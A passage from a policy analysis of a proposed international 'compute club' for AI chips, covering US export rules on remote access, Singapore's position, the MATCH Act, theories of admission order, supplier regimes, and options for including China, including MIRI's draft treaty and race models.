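Under the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, a country escaped the cap only if it was on a list of friendly countries, and more than a hundred were not. Now a country needs a licence only if it is on a list of countries considered risky. This offends far fewer governments, but countries not on a risk list have nothing further to earn, so the United States has less to offer them in return for better behaviour.

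The exemption for American companies also creates tiers inside each of the five countries. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips freely while local operators and those from third countries apply for licences. This is convenient for the American government because it can supervise its own companies directly, but it makes the host country more dependent on foreign cloud providers. The exemption also weakens the leverage that licensing gives the United States over the host government, because local customers can still rent compute from a nearby American data centre whatever their government does about smuggling or safety.

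The control on remote use closes a gap that any club would face. Until November, Chinese companies barred from buying the best Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The control also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future purchases. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

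Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is far fewer than the clusters that train frontier models contain. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole, so a company can't avoid it by splitting an order among linked sites. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on machines that don't share a fast network, but it could more easily use them to run many copies of a finished model.

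To comply, data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A compute club would need the same information to know who was training what, so data centres may get into the habit of making checks that a club could use. But the checks are for Chinese ownership and don't cover what customers are doing, so an American or Brazilian company could train a dangerous model in the same building without being questioned.

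Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require new chip licences, or downgrade them in the American export control system. It may also ban exports to the companies involved. Import restrictions would work much like the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, and would put pressure even on countries that care little about chips. But the department itself decides how much smuggling a government has tolerated, so a country can't be sure what it has to do to stay in its tier.

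The rule has already been costly for sellers of computing time. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. Nvidia can probably sell the chips elsewhere, but an operator that has built a data centre in Malaysia for Chinese tenants can't move it. Resistance to such rules is therefore likely to be strongest in the countries that host data centres.

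### Singapore's position

Singapore was among the first seven states to sign the Pax Silica declaration. On 15 November 2026 it also signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to help protect sensitive technology. Within about a day of signing, it learned from the announcement of the new licences that the United States considered it a diversion risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the licences, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, but news reports and Morrison Foerster date the announcement to the 16th.

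Chip sales through Singapore gave grounds for concern. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but companies there use only 1 percent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Tham (2026), *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the chips sold through Singapore go straight to buyers in other countries. American attention had also turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-East Asia.

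Singapore's police and customs had already opened an investigation into several companies in February 2025, and American officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents on site that June. According to Garekar, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that American investigators did little to help in return. The day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate further American checks. He added that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. The threat of a lower tier may have encouraged this offer, though Singapore had allowed such a check before the threat.

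Pax Silica does not appear to work as a club for chips. Comparing its membership with the licence requirements shows no pattern of members getting chips on better terms than outsiders.

| Country | Signed the Pax Silica declaration? | Licence for chips bought by its own companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, United Kingdom | Yes, in December 2025 | No |
| Singapore | Yes, in December 2025 | Yes |
| Canada, Mexico | Not when Bean wrote in 2026 | No |
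| Indonesia | Not when Bean wrote in 2026 | Yes |

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed in San Francisco, seem to be in the same position as Singapore because they have long been on one of the older lists for which the rule restores licences.

Signing Pax Silica adds nothing to the access premium described in the ten-state example. Mexican companies can buy chips without a licence although their government hasn't signed, while Singaporean companies need one even though Singapore signed on the first day. States stay in Pax Silica because membership requires almost nothing of them. If the United States now asked the signatories to accept inspectors or to test frontier models before release, they would have little reason to agree, since the record so far suggests that they would get the same chips either way.

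The example can also show how this kind of uncertainty would weaken the incentive to stay in a real club. At q = 0.5, where outside suppliers can replace half the value of the club's chips, a member gets 30 and a state that leaves gets 28. Suppose there is a probability p that the club's suppliers will cut off a member that has kept all the rules, leaving it with outside chips worth 10 instead of club chips worth 20. Membership is then worth 30 − 10p on average, so a state has reason to stay only while p is at most 0.2. A milder measure that was certain to happen, such as a licence requirement that delayed deliveries and lowered the value of a member's chips from 20 to 18, would also use up the whole margin.

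A defender of the American rule could rightly reply that no coalition should exempt a trading hub from checks just because its government signed a declaration. A compute club would also need to restrict a member whose territory smugglers were using. Singapore's case is different because Pax Silica had not specified what level of diversion was acceptable or what Singapore would lose by exceeding it. The declaration and the licences also came from separate parts of the American government. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Bureau's press release credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The officials who invited Singapore to join therefore probably had little control over the benefit that would have made joining worthwhile.

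Signing Pax Silica may yet help. On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister and the American official in charge of export controls agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" by users in Singapore. If those talks produce quick licences or an exemption for companies that pass an ownership check, Singapore will have better terms than the other four countries on the list. But it will have negotiated those terms separately with Washington, and the other signatories will have no claim to them.

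## Choosing the founders and the order of admission

A club can admit most countries later, but it can't open while a major supplier stays outside and sells to anyone who asks. That supplier's customers would have no reason to accept safety rules. The damage the supplier could do depends on what outsiders lack.

| Supplier | What it provides | What outsiders would gain if it stayed out and sold freely |
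|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs, much of the cloud, parts for foreign chipmaking tools | Nearly everything the club has to offer |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing and packaging | A leading foundry for their own designs |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | The part that now limits Huawei's output |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | The means to build leading factories, over several years |
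| Japan | Etching, deposition and older lithography tools | Replacements for tools that other suppliers refuse to sell |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines | Very little, because hardly anyone but ASML can use them |

South Korea could do the quickest damage from outside the club, since legal sales of its memory would ease Huawei's worst shortage. Dutch machines would take years to start producing chips, but the factories that used them would then make outsiders permanently independent of the club. Germany could interrupt the club's own supply of machines but could do little to help outsiders, so its membership is less urgent.

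The ten-state example gives a rough test of which suppliers are indispensable. States stay in that club while q, the share of the chips' value that they could get outside, is at most 0.6. Suppose q is 0.3 with every supplier inside. A supplier that stayed out and replaced half of the value that outsiders lack would raise q to 0.65, and the club would fail. A supplier that replaced only a quarter would raise q to about 0.48, which the club could survive. But two such suppliers together would raise it to 0.65, so the designer has to test combinations of absent states as well as single ones.

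Taiwan raises a legal difficulty too, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and a compute club could do the same.

### Bargaining with the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States barred its companies from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell theirs. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. Japan's new controls took effect that July and the Netherlands' in September, so bargaining brought in two indispensable suppliers within eleven months of the American rule. Both countries acted under their own laws and kept control of their export licences.

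The Dutch controls covered some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. ASML had never shipped its most advanced machines to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

Bargaining also left a large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories, even types they can no longer sell there. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. This work in China can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, so neither government has had much reason to stop it.

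### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is an attempt to close such gaps by threatening the allies. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version on 13 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would have banned sales of deep ultraviolet machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

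A substitute text for the House committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is more patient. It sets out these steps:

1. American diplomats start asking allied suppliers at once to match American controls, including those on servicing.
2. Within 90 days, American agencies review which tools are chokepoints and which factories in China and other "countries of concern" make advanced chips.
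3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has complied or send Congress a list of those that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking verifiable steps.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to tools from the listed countries. One method is to restrict what foreign companies may do with the American components inside their machines.
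5. The department may lift these controls once an ally has matched them, but must restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The law would expire after five years.

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, an advocacy group that supports it. According to a July news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the Act was going into a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to finish this year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the Act too broad and has said it may slip to next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

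The threat has so far united America's partners against it. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes plans for a direct appeal to Congress. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but also offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

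Revenue is a concern as well as sovereignty. IO+ puts China's share of ASML's net revenue at about a fifth, while Stanciuc cites nearly a third for last year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster.

A ban on servicing would probably slow China's chip factories without shutting them, though its effect is uncertain. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's advanced tools could stop working within a year without servicing. But most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could stay at the factories for higher pay, and Chinese suppliers can replace some parts. Lithography machines would be much harder to keep running than etching or deposition tools.

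The mild form of the threat is also more credible than the extreme one. If the United States cut ASML off from American technology altogether, ASML would struggle to build machines for Intel and TSMC, which American chip designers depend on, and the Dutch government knows this. If the United States only forbade ASML to put American components in machines for Chinese customers, ASML's other customers would be unaffected, so the United States could carry out that threat with much less harm to itself.

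ChinaTalk cites the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe as a case in which coercion failed. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline, but European governments told companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less risky, because talks with the allies have gone on for years and the bill threatens particular companies' profits rather than anything those countries consider vital. It also expects the allies to mind the act less than other recent disputes with Washington, such as the one over Greenland, although their reaction since November suggests that they mind it a good deal.

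A more basic weakness of coercion is that it can't make a state do the work a compute club needs from its founders. American law can cover a Dutch machine because it contains American parts, but it can't make Dutch officials look hard for smugglers or make the Dutch government support strict safety rules. A state that joined under threat would also bring its resentment to every vote on the rules. The designer could still use a deadline to prevent endless talks, provided an offer came with it. The House text takes a small step towards an offer by requiring a report on what further incentives the allies might need. A founding vote on the rules and a guaranteed share of the club's chips would be much better offers than anything in the bill.

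### Admitting the ambitious first

Once the indispensable suppliers have joined, the club can choose the order in which everyone else joins. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an agreement will go deeper if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later.

Their example has 31 states that vote on one policy for all of them. Suppose the policy is the number of inspections each large data centre receives a year. State 1 wants 30, state 2 wants 29, and so on down to state 31, which wants none. Changing the policy takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes.

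At 10 inspections, the number state 21 wants, only the 20 states before it want more, and they are one vote short of changing the policy. At 20, the number state 11 wants, only the 20 states after it want fewer, and they are also one vote short. No policy between 10 and 20 can therefore be voted out, so the agreement can settle anywhere in that range.

Over time the policy tends to get stuck at the lower end. Suppose all the governments slowly become more worried about AI and want more inspections. Nothing changes until 21 of them, a majority, find the existing policy too weak. The 21st state will support only a small increase, so from then on the policy rises no faster than that state's wishes, even if the first 20 would like to go much further.

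Suppose the seven most ambitious states start alone. They want between 24 and 30 inspections, and changing the policy takes five votes, so they settle on a number from 26 to 28. If they choose 26 and then admit the others one at a time, in order of ambition, the newcomers will want fewer inspections but won't have the votes to reduce the number until the club has 15 members. The number then falls gradually, reaching about 20 when all 31 states have joined. The same states, with the same preferences and voting rule, can therefore end up with 20 inspections or 10, depending on who joined first. If the club instead admits each state only once it wants 26 inspections, the number needn't fall.

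Downs, Rocke and Barsoom support their argument with the history of the European Union and a comparison of twenty environmental agreements. The European Community began with six states, partly because others in Western Europe were unwilling to integrate their economies as much. This fits the model, but states that eager might have integrated deeply under any admission rule. Twenty agreements are also too few to separate the effect of starting small from the effects of other differences, such as whether a treaty covers a river or the ozone layer.

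### When members can owe different things

Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) objects that the result depends on every member adopting the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant state weakens the policy for everyone. The assumption also has an odd consequence in the founding group of seven, where state 1 would like 30 inspections but could cut back to 26 and still comply.

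Many agreements set different obligations for different members. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both allowed members different levels of pollution. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of countries to invite and a separate policy for each. The agreement takes effect if every invited country accepts. Otherwise, another state may get to make a proposal. A reluctant state can then accept a small obligation while the ambitious states keep their large ones. The others would gain nothing by leaving it out and would lose its contribution, so the trade-off between breadth and depth disappears.

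Gilligan points to several agreements whose founders wanted as many members as possible. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) started in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies of the time, and soon included India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. The International Monetary Fund opened with 39 members, about 89 percent of market economies. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted.

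The later history of world trade fits both sides of this dispute. Under the GATT, each member negotiated its own tariffs, and several codes on other subjects were optional. Membership grew for decades while tariffs fell. The WTO replaced the GATT in 1995 and required members to accept nearly all of its agreements as a single package. Their next round of talks began in 2001 and never produced the broad agreement they had planned. The package rule was one difficulty, but by then the talks also covered harder subjects such as farm subsidies.

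Whether a compute club should admit reluctant states early depends on the rule. Members can easily have different obligations on chip registers, audits and incident reports, and a state that does little in these areas doesn't force others to do less. Gilligan's argument applies here, and the club should welcome reluctant states early. But the club can't safely let the rules for the largest training runs vary between members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right about rules of that kind, provided that the states voting on them are the ones the club admits in order of ambition.

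Gilligan's other objection, which is harder for the club to answer, is that a state outvoted in an international body can refuse to sign or can leave, whereas a district outvoted in a national parliament still has to obey the law. Suppose the seven founders are states 1 to 5 and two indispensable suppliers that want very few inspections, states 20 and 21. Under the voting rule, the five ambitious states can keep the policy between 26 and 28 inspections. (With a third reluctant supplier in place of state 5, it could settle as low as 11.) But either supplier could leave rather than accept 26 inspections, and break the club by selling to everyone. Whatever the voting rule, the club can be only as strict at its founding as the least willing indispensable supplier will accept, after whatever the others can offer it.

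### How the supplier regimes grew

The supplier regimes have tried both small and large beginnings.

| Regime | Founding members | Members now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | 48 | about 7 times |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | 35 | 5 times |
| Australia Group | 15 | 42, plus the European Union | nearly 3 times |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 | 42 | 1.3 times |

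The seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, a rival of the other six that could have supplied any country they refused. The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime were the United States and six close allies. Both groups began with the states whose exports mattered most at the time, and added others as more countries learned to make the goods or became transit points for them.

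The mix of members probably matters more than the number of founders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was still able to deepen its rules after growing to several times its original size. In 1992 it added controls on dual-use goods, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 members, including Russia, and has lately struggled to update its control lists over Russian objections. Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. All the regimes decide by consensus, so one hostile member can block a change whether a group has seven members or 48.

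A doctoral dissertation from Brandeis University describes supplier regimes as cartels that form after shocks. These suppliers withhold goods for security rather than to raise prices, but like the members of an ordinary cartel, each is tempted to sell to customers the others have refused. A shock such as India's 1974 nuclear test makes the danger clear to every supplier at once, and for a while each fears the spread of the goods more than the loss of business. The MATCH Act may be benefiting from a smaller shock of this kind, since IO+ reports that a controversy over Nvidia and possible chip smuggling has intensified the debate.

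If this account is right, founders will have only a short time to agree, possibly after a serious AI accident, and governments will then take up whatever plan is ready. A designer should therefore write the founding terms beforehand, listing the indispensable suppliers and what each would receive. Suppliers that start bargaining without a draft may still be negotiating when the alarm has faded.

Countries that join later may not be the best qualified. Christina Davis (2023), in *Discriminatory Clubs*, finds that geopolitical alignment drives admission to international organisations, even those with technical or economic purposes. Friendly states may cooperate more easily, and members trust them more with secrets. But a compute club that followed this pattern would admit allies with careless customs services ahead of well-run countries with an independent foreign policy. The founders could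 limit this by writing down the admission requirements before they know who will apply.

### A small founding group or early breadth

The main attraction of a small founding group is speed. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan control nearly everything in the table above. They could limit the supply of advanced chips as soon as they agreed, and write strict rules for frontier training before less willing states had a vote.

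Five members may be too few for other purposes. In the ten-state example at q = 0.5, a club of five left its members no better off than before and broke up under retaliation. The real founders would be stronger than five average states and would host most of the world's AI compute, but a dangerous model could still spread, or a smuggler operate, in many places outside the club.

Admitting many states early also reaches them before they have made other arrangements. A government that has filled its data centres with Huawei's chips, and trained its engineers to use them, will gain less from joining in 2029 than it would have in 2027. States that have just been shut out may also look for other suppliers together. And countries that helped to negotiate the terms will find it harder to dismiss the club as a cartel of rich exporters.

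The main argument against a large founding group is that less willing states would have an equal vote. With 40 founders, the shared rules for large training runs would start near the level those states could accept, and could be tightened only once they agreed. Negotiations would also take longer, and the club would have no control over chips bought in the meantime.

Tiers remove much of this conflict, because the club can admit many members from the start while giving only a few of them votes. The five suppliers would found the core with one or two states that care a great deal about safety and could press the others to do more. Any other state could become an associate at once by accepting a chip register, the common rules for very large training runs and a few lighter duties. Few associates would host such runs at first, so strict rules would place little burden on most of them. Associates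 could not vote to weaken those rules, and each could move into the core once it was willing to accept the core's existing practices.

Under this arrangement, associates would have to trust rules that they had no part in writing, and some large buyers, such as India or Saudi Arabia, may refuse. The core would then have to decide whether bringing in such a state's compute justified giving it a founding vote. It could well do so if the state might soon host frontier training, even if that meant a somewhat weaker rule, because a strict rule would not apply to a dangerous model trained outside the club.

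## Placing China and other rival suppliers

China fits none of the tiers described so far. It is the second-largest user of AI compute after the United States, and its best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading closed ones. It makes few AI chips for now, but it could one day sell them to states the club had refused. The club could keep China outside, admit it as a full member, give it a separate status with its own obligations, or make an agreement with a second club led by China. The supplier regimes have tried the first two. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in 2004, while the Missile Technology Control Regime has never accepted the application China made that year.

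### Four options

| Option | Access premium for other states | Diversion | Voting | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China outside | Shrinks as Huawei's exports grow | Chinese buyers keep paying smugglers | China has no say | The rules don't reach Chinese developers |
| Full member | Highest, because no large supplier is left outside | Less smuggling to China, but more chips there to hide | China can block anything that needs consensus | Nearly all frontier developers, under rules both powers accept |
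| Separate status | High, if China agrees not to supply outsiders | Falls if China's legal quota is large enough | China has a say only over its own obligations | The largest Chinese training runs |
| Two linked clubs | High, if neither club supplies states the other has expelled | Each club polices its own members | Separate, but common rules need both clubs | Both blocs, for the rules they share |

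Leaving China out would limit safety by more than its share of the world's compute suggests, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, the developers in each of two blocs together have a 5 percent chance of causing one in a given year without safety rules, and a 1 percent chance with them. The combined risk is just under 10 percent if neither bloc adopts rules, about 6 percent if one does, and about 2 percent if both do. Even if one bloc's rules eliminated its own risk, the other bloc's 5 percent risk would remain.

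Full membership for China would raise the access premium the most. It would bring q, the outside supply in the ten-state example, close to zero, so the club could enforce the doubly demanding rules that failed once q passed 0.2. But China would gain a large stock of chips that it could keep if it left, and a veto over any decision the club makes by consensus.

A separate status might oblige China to register its large data centres, report its largest training runs and refuse to supply chips to states the club had expelled. In return, China could buy a yearly quota of chips, but it would have no vote on other members' obligations. China's government would probably resent the status itself, as the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore resented theirs under the American rule of 2025, and it is in a much stronger position than they were to refuse it.

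Linking two clubs would avoid the need for a common voting system. Their agreement would need shared rules for the largest training runs and a promise by each club not to supply states that the other had expelled. Without that promise, the clubs would probably compete for members by asking less of them. At q = 0.5, a state in the ten-state club gets 30 if it stays, 28 if it leaves for a rival's chips, and 18 if it leaves and the rival turns it away.

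The two clubs would also need a way to check each other's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending everything a chip does through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. If one bloc tried to exploit a back door in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would expose it. Countries outside both blocs could trust the chip too, as long as the blocs didn't collude. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the mechanism from tampering, and nobody has yet built one secure enough for that.

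Other potential rivals are easier to place. The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could become a large seller of computing time, but only with chips from the club's suppliers. The club could stop deliveries if either country failed to check its customers, so it could probably manage both as associates.

### A draft agreement with China as a founder

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the most detailed case for including China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, which is AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A compute club would require much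 less, but it would also have to hold rivals to a common limit.

They argue for inclusion because a halt can last only as long as the lead of whoever accepts it. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The same reasoning applies to milder rules. If a club without China wants to stay ahead, it can delay a dangerous model for more tests only for about as long as its lead lasts.

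The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

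An executive council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. They make decisions by consensus, and each can veto proposals from the technical body that runs the inspections. Other states can join the agreement, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions or make them full council members. Until the council adds full members, the agreement in effect has a core tier of two states, and all other members are associates.

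Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales of chips or chipmaking tools to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Non-members could still rent compute in member states, where inspectors would monitor the chips, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off this access too. If a non-member appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

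Scher and colleagues expect an American and Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states. About 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to those two countries, so a supplier such as the Netherlands or South Korea that refused to join would find few customers outside the coalition. If China were not a member, the same supplier could do the club much more damage, because China would buy almost anything it offered.

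The draft treats chipmaking tools more strictly than chips, even among members. The council must unanimously approve every sale of tools, based on the risk that the buyer will divert them or withdraw. Chips become outdated within a few years, but a factory can keep supplying a country long after that country withdraws. The rule also covers sales within a country, so Intel would need China's consent to buy American tools, and SMIC would need American consent to buy Chinese ones. Neither government seems likely to agree to this before a serious accident.

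Leaving is also difficult on paper. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would keep members from leaving with their chips, if anyone could enforce it. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Threats against the United States or China would be even less credible, since both have nuclear weapons. One remedy they mention is a switch that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

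The draft comes with a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
2. The two governments set up secure channels between senior officials, give each other notice of major training runs, and make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems and where their data centres are. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
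3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them, while more countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe and on preparing society for it.
6. They build it under continued supervision.

The early stages would be useful even to governments that never intend to reach the fourth. They require no shared votes or transfer of chips, so the United States and China could begin them while China is still outside the club. Scher and colleagues concede that the full agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI, and that neither government yet has the political will for it.

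### Why the leader of a race might join

A state that expects to win an AI race has an obvious reason to refuse an agreement between equals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies its model of defection to the decision to join as well. There are two players. An agreement that keeps them roughly equal is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth W, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is a state's chance of winning if it doesn't, racing is worth

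p × W × (1 − d)

and the state should join if this is less than 1.

Suppose a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a state with an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe values victory 1.5 times as much as an agreement. Of 100 such races, 20 end in catastrophe, 64 in victory and 16 in defeat. The victories are worth 64 × 1.5 = 96 in total, while 100 agreements would be worth 100, so the state should join. It gives up a 64 percent chance of an outcome worth only 50 percent more than the agreement, and avoids a 36 percent chance of losing everything.

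The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. With the paper's own example values, which put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the same 100 races are worth 108 and the leader stays out. It joins only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 17 percent, or above about 38 percent if victory is worth 2. The 10 percent figure is adjusted up from a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. The paper assumes a higher risk for an unrestrained race because the survey allowed for possible cooperation between countries.

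If the leader expects slightly more from racing than from an agreement, the weaker side can make up the difference through concessions. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning expects 0.27 from racing, compared with 1 from an agreement. It could make the agreement 8 percent more valuable to the leader, perhaps by admitting more inspectors or accepting a smaller quota of chips, and still do better than by racing. In a compute club, this would favour a separate status for China over full equality.

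Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more attractive than it should, as the paper acknowledges. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than go extinct. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 16 defeats in the first example would add 4.8 and raise the value of racing to 100.8, so the leader would narrowly prefer to race. The model's result also depends on how dangerous governments believe the race is, whatever the true risk. A president who thought the danger was 2 percent would have no reason to join on these terms.

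### The case for keeping China outside

Scher and colleagues cite 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei as proposals to "race ahead while slowing opponents". On this view, a lead gives the club's developers time for safety work they would skip if a rival were close behind. Selling chips to China would shrink that lead quickly. A tenth of Nvidia's expected 2026 output would equal 2.3 million H100s, more than two and a half times everything Huawei will make this year.

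The effect of a lead over China on safety would depend on how the club's developers used it. American companies also race one another, and a company three months ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of a rival in California. That domestic competition would use up the lead unless the club required the extra testing.

China could also obstruct the club as a member. If decisions required consensus, it could hold up any tightening of the rules, as Russia has done with Wassenaar's control lists. It would also receive the members' confidential warnings about suspicious buyers. Many of the buyers trying to get round chip controls are Chinese, so the warnings would reach the government best placed to help them. MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. Sharing everything makes sense if both governments are enforcing the same limits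 on everyone, but not if one is still trying to keep chips from the other.

Critics of exclusion reply that it speeds up China's self-reliance. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, and their orders help pay for the next generation. The Chinese government also has more reason to subsidise memory plants and lithography research when American chips aren't freely on sale. Eventually China could supply itself and anyone else, with no safety conditions attached. The club would then lack China's cooperation and have little power over China's customers.

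The critics are probably right about the incentives, but Huawei's shortage of memory limits its output however many customers it has, and Epoch AI expects the company to still be well behind Nvidia in 2030. Exclusion therefore seems unlikely to do the club much harm before then, provided the club keeps control of memory and tools as well as finished chips.

The club has a reason to negotiate with China early, because its bargaining position could be much worse after 2030. Access to the club's chips is worth most to China while Huawei's are scarce and slow. If China could make good chips in quantity, it would accept far fewer inspections in exchange for foreign chips. The club could reduce China's incentive to catch up by selling it some finished chips while withholding chipmaking tools, but every chip sold would also narrow the club's lead. That is a bad trade for a government that cares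 mainly about staying ahead, but a better one for a government that wants Chinese developers under common rules before they build something dangerous.

### China's offer to other states

China has founded its own organisation, which any state can join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Togo, Tanzania, Georgia and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). That makes at least 37 signatories.

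Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the treaty's terms. It has no membership criteria, but a council of all the members approves each application. It covers only civilian AI and takes effect after three ratifications, and members can leave with a year's notice. Its aims include wider access to AI, shared technical standards, open-source development and a platform to match supply with demand among members. It also aims to address AI risks, but the only duty Magliveras describes for members is to pay their contributions.

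WAICO's council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present. If 37 states joined, 25 could hold a meeting and 17 of them could pass a decision, even if China objected. China will have more influence than its one vote gives it, because it devised the organisation and will host it in Shanghai. Still, a government that would be an associate in a compute club, bound by rules it did not help write, can have a full vote in WAICO. Magliveras expects WAICO to appeal more to Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America, than to Western states.

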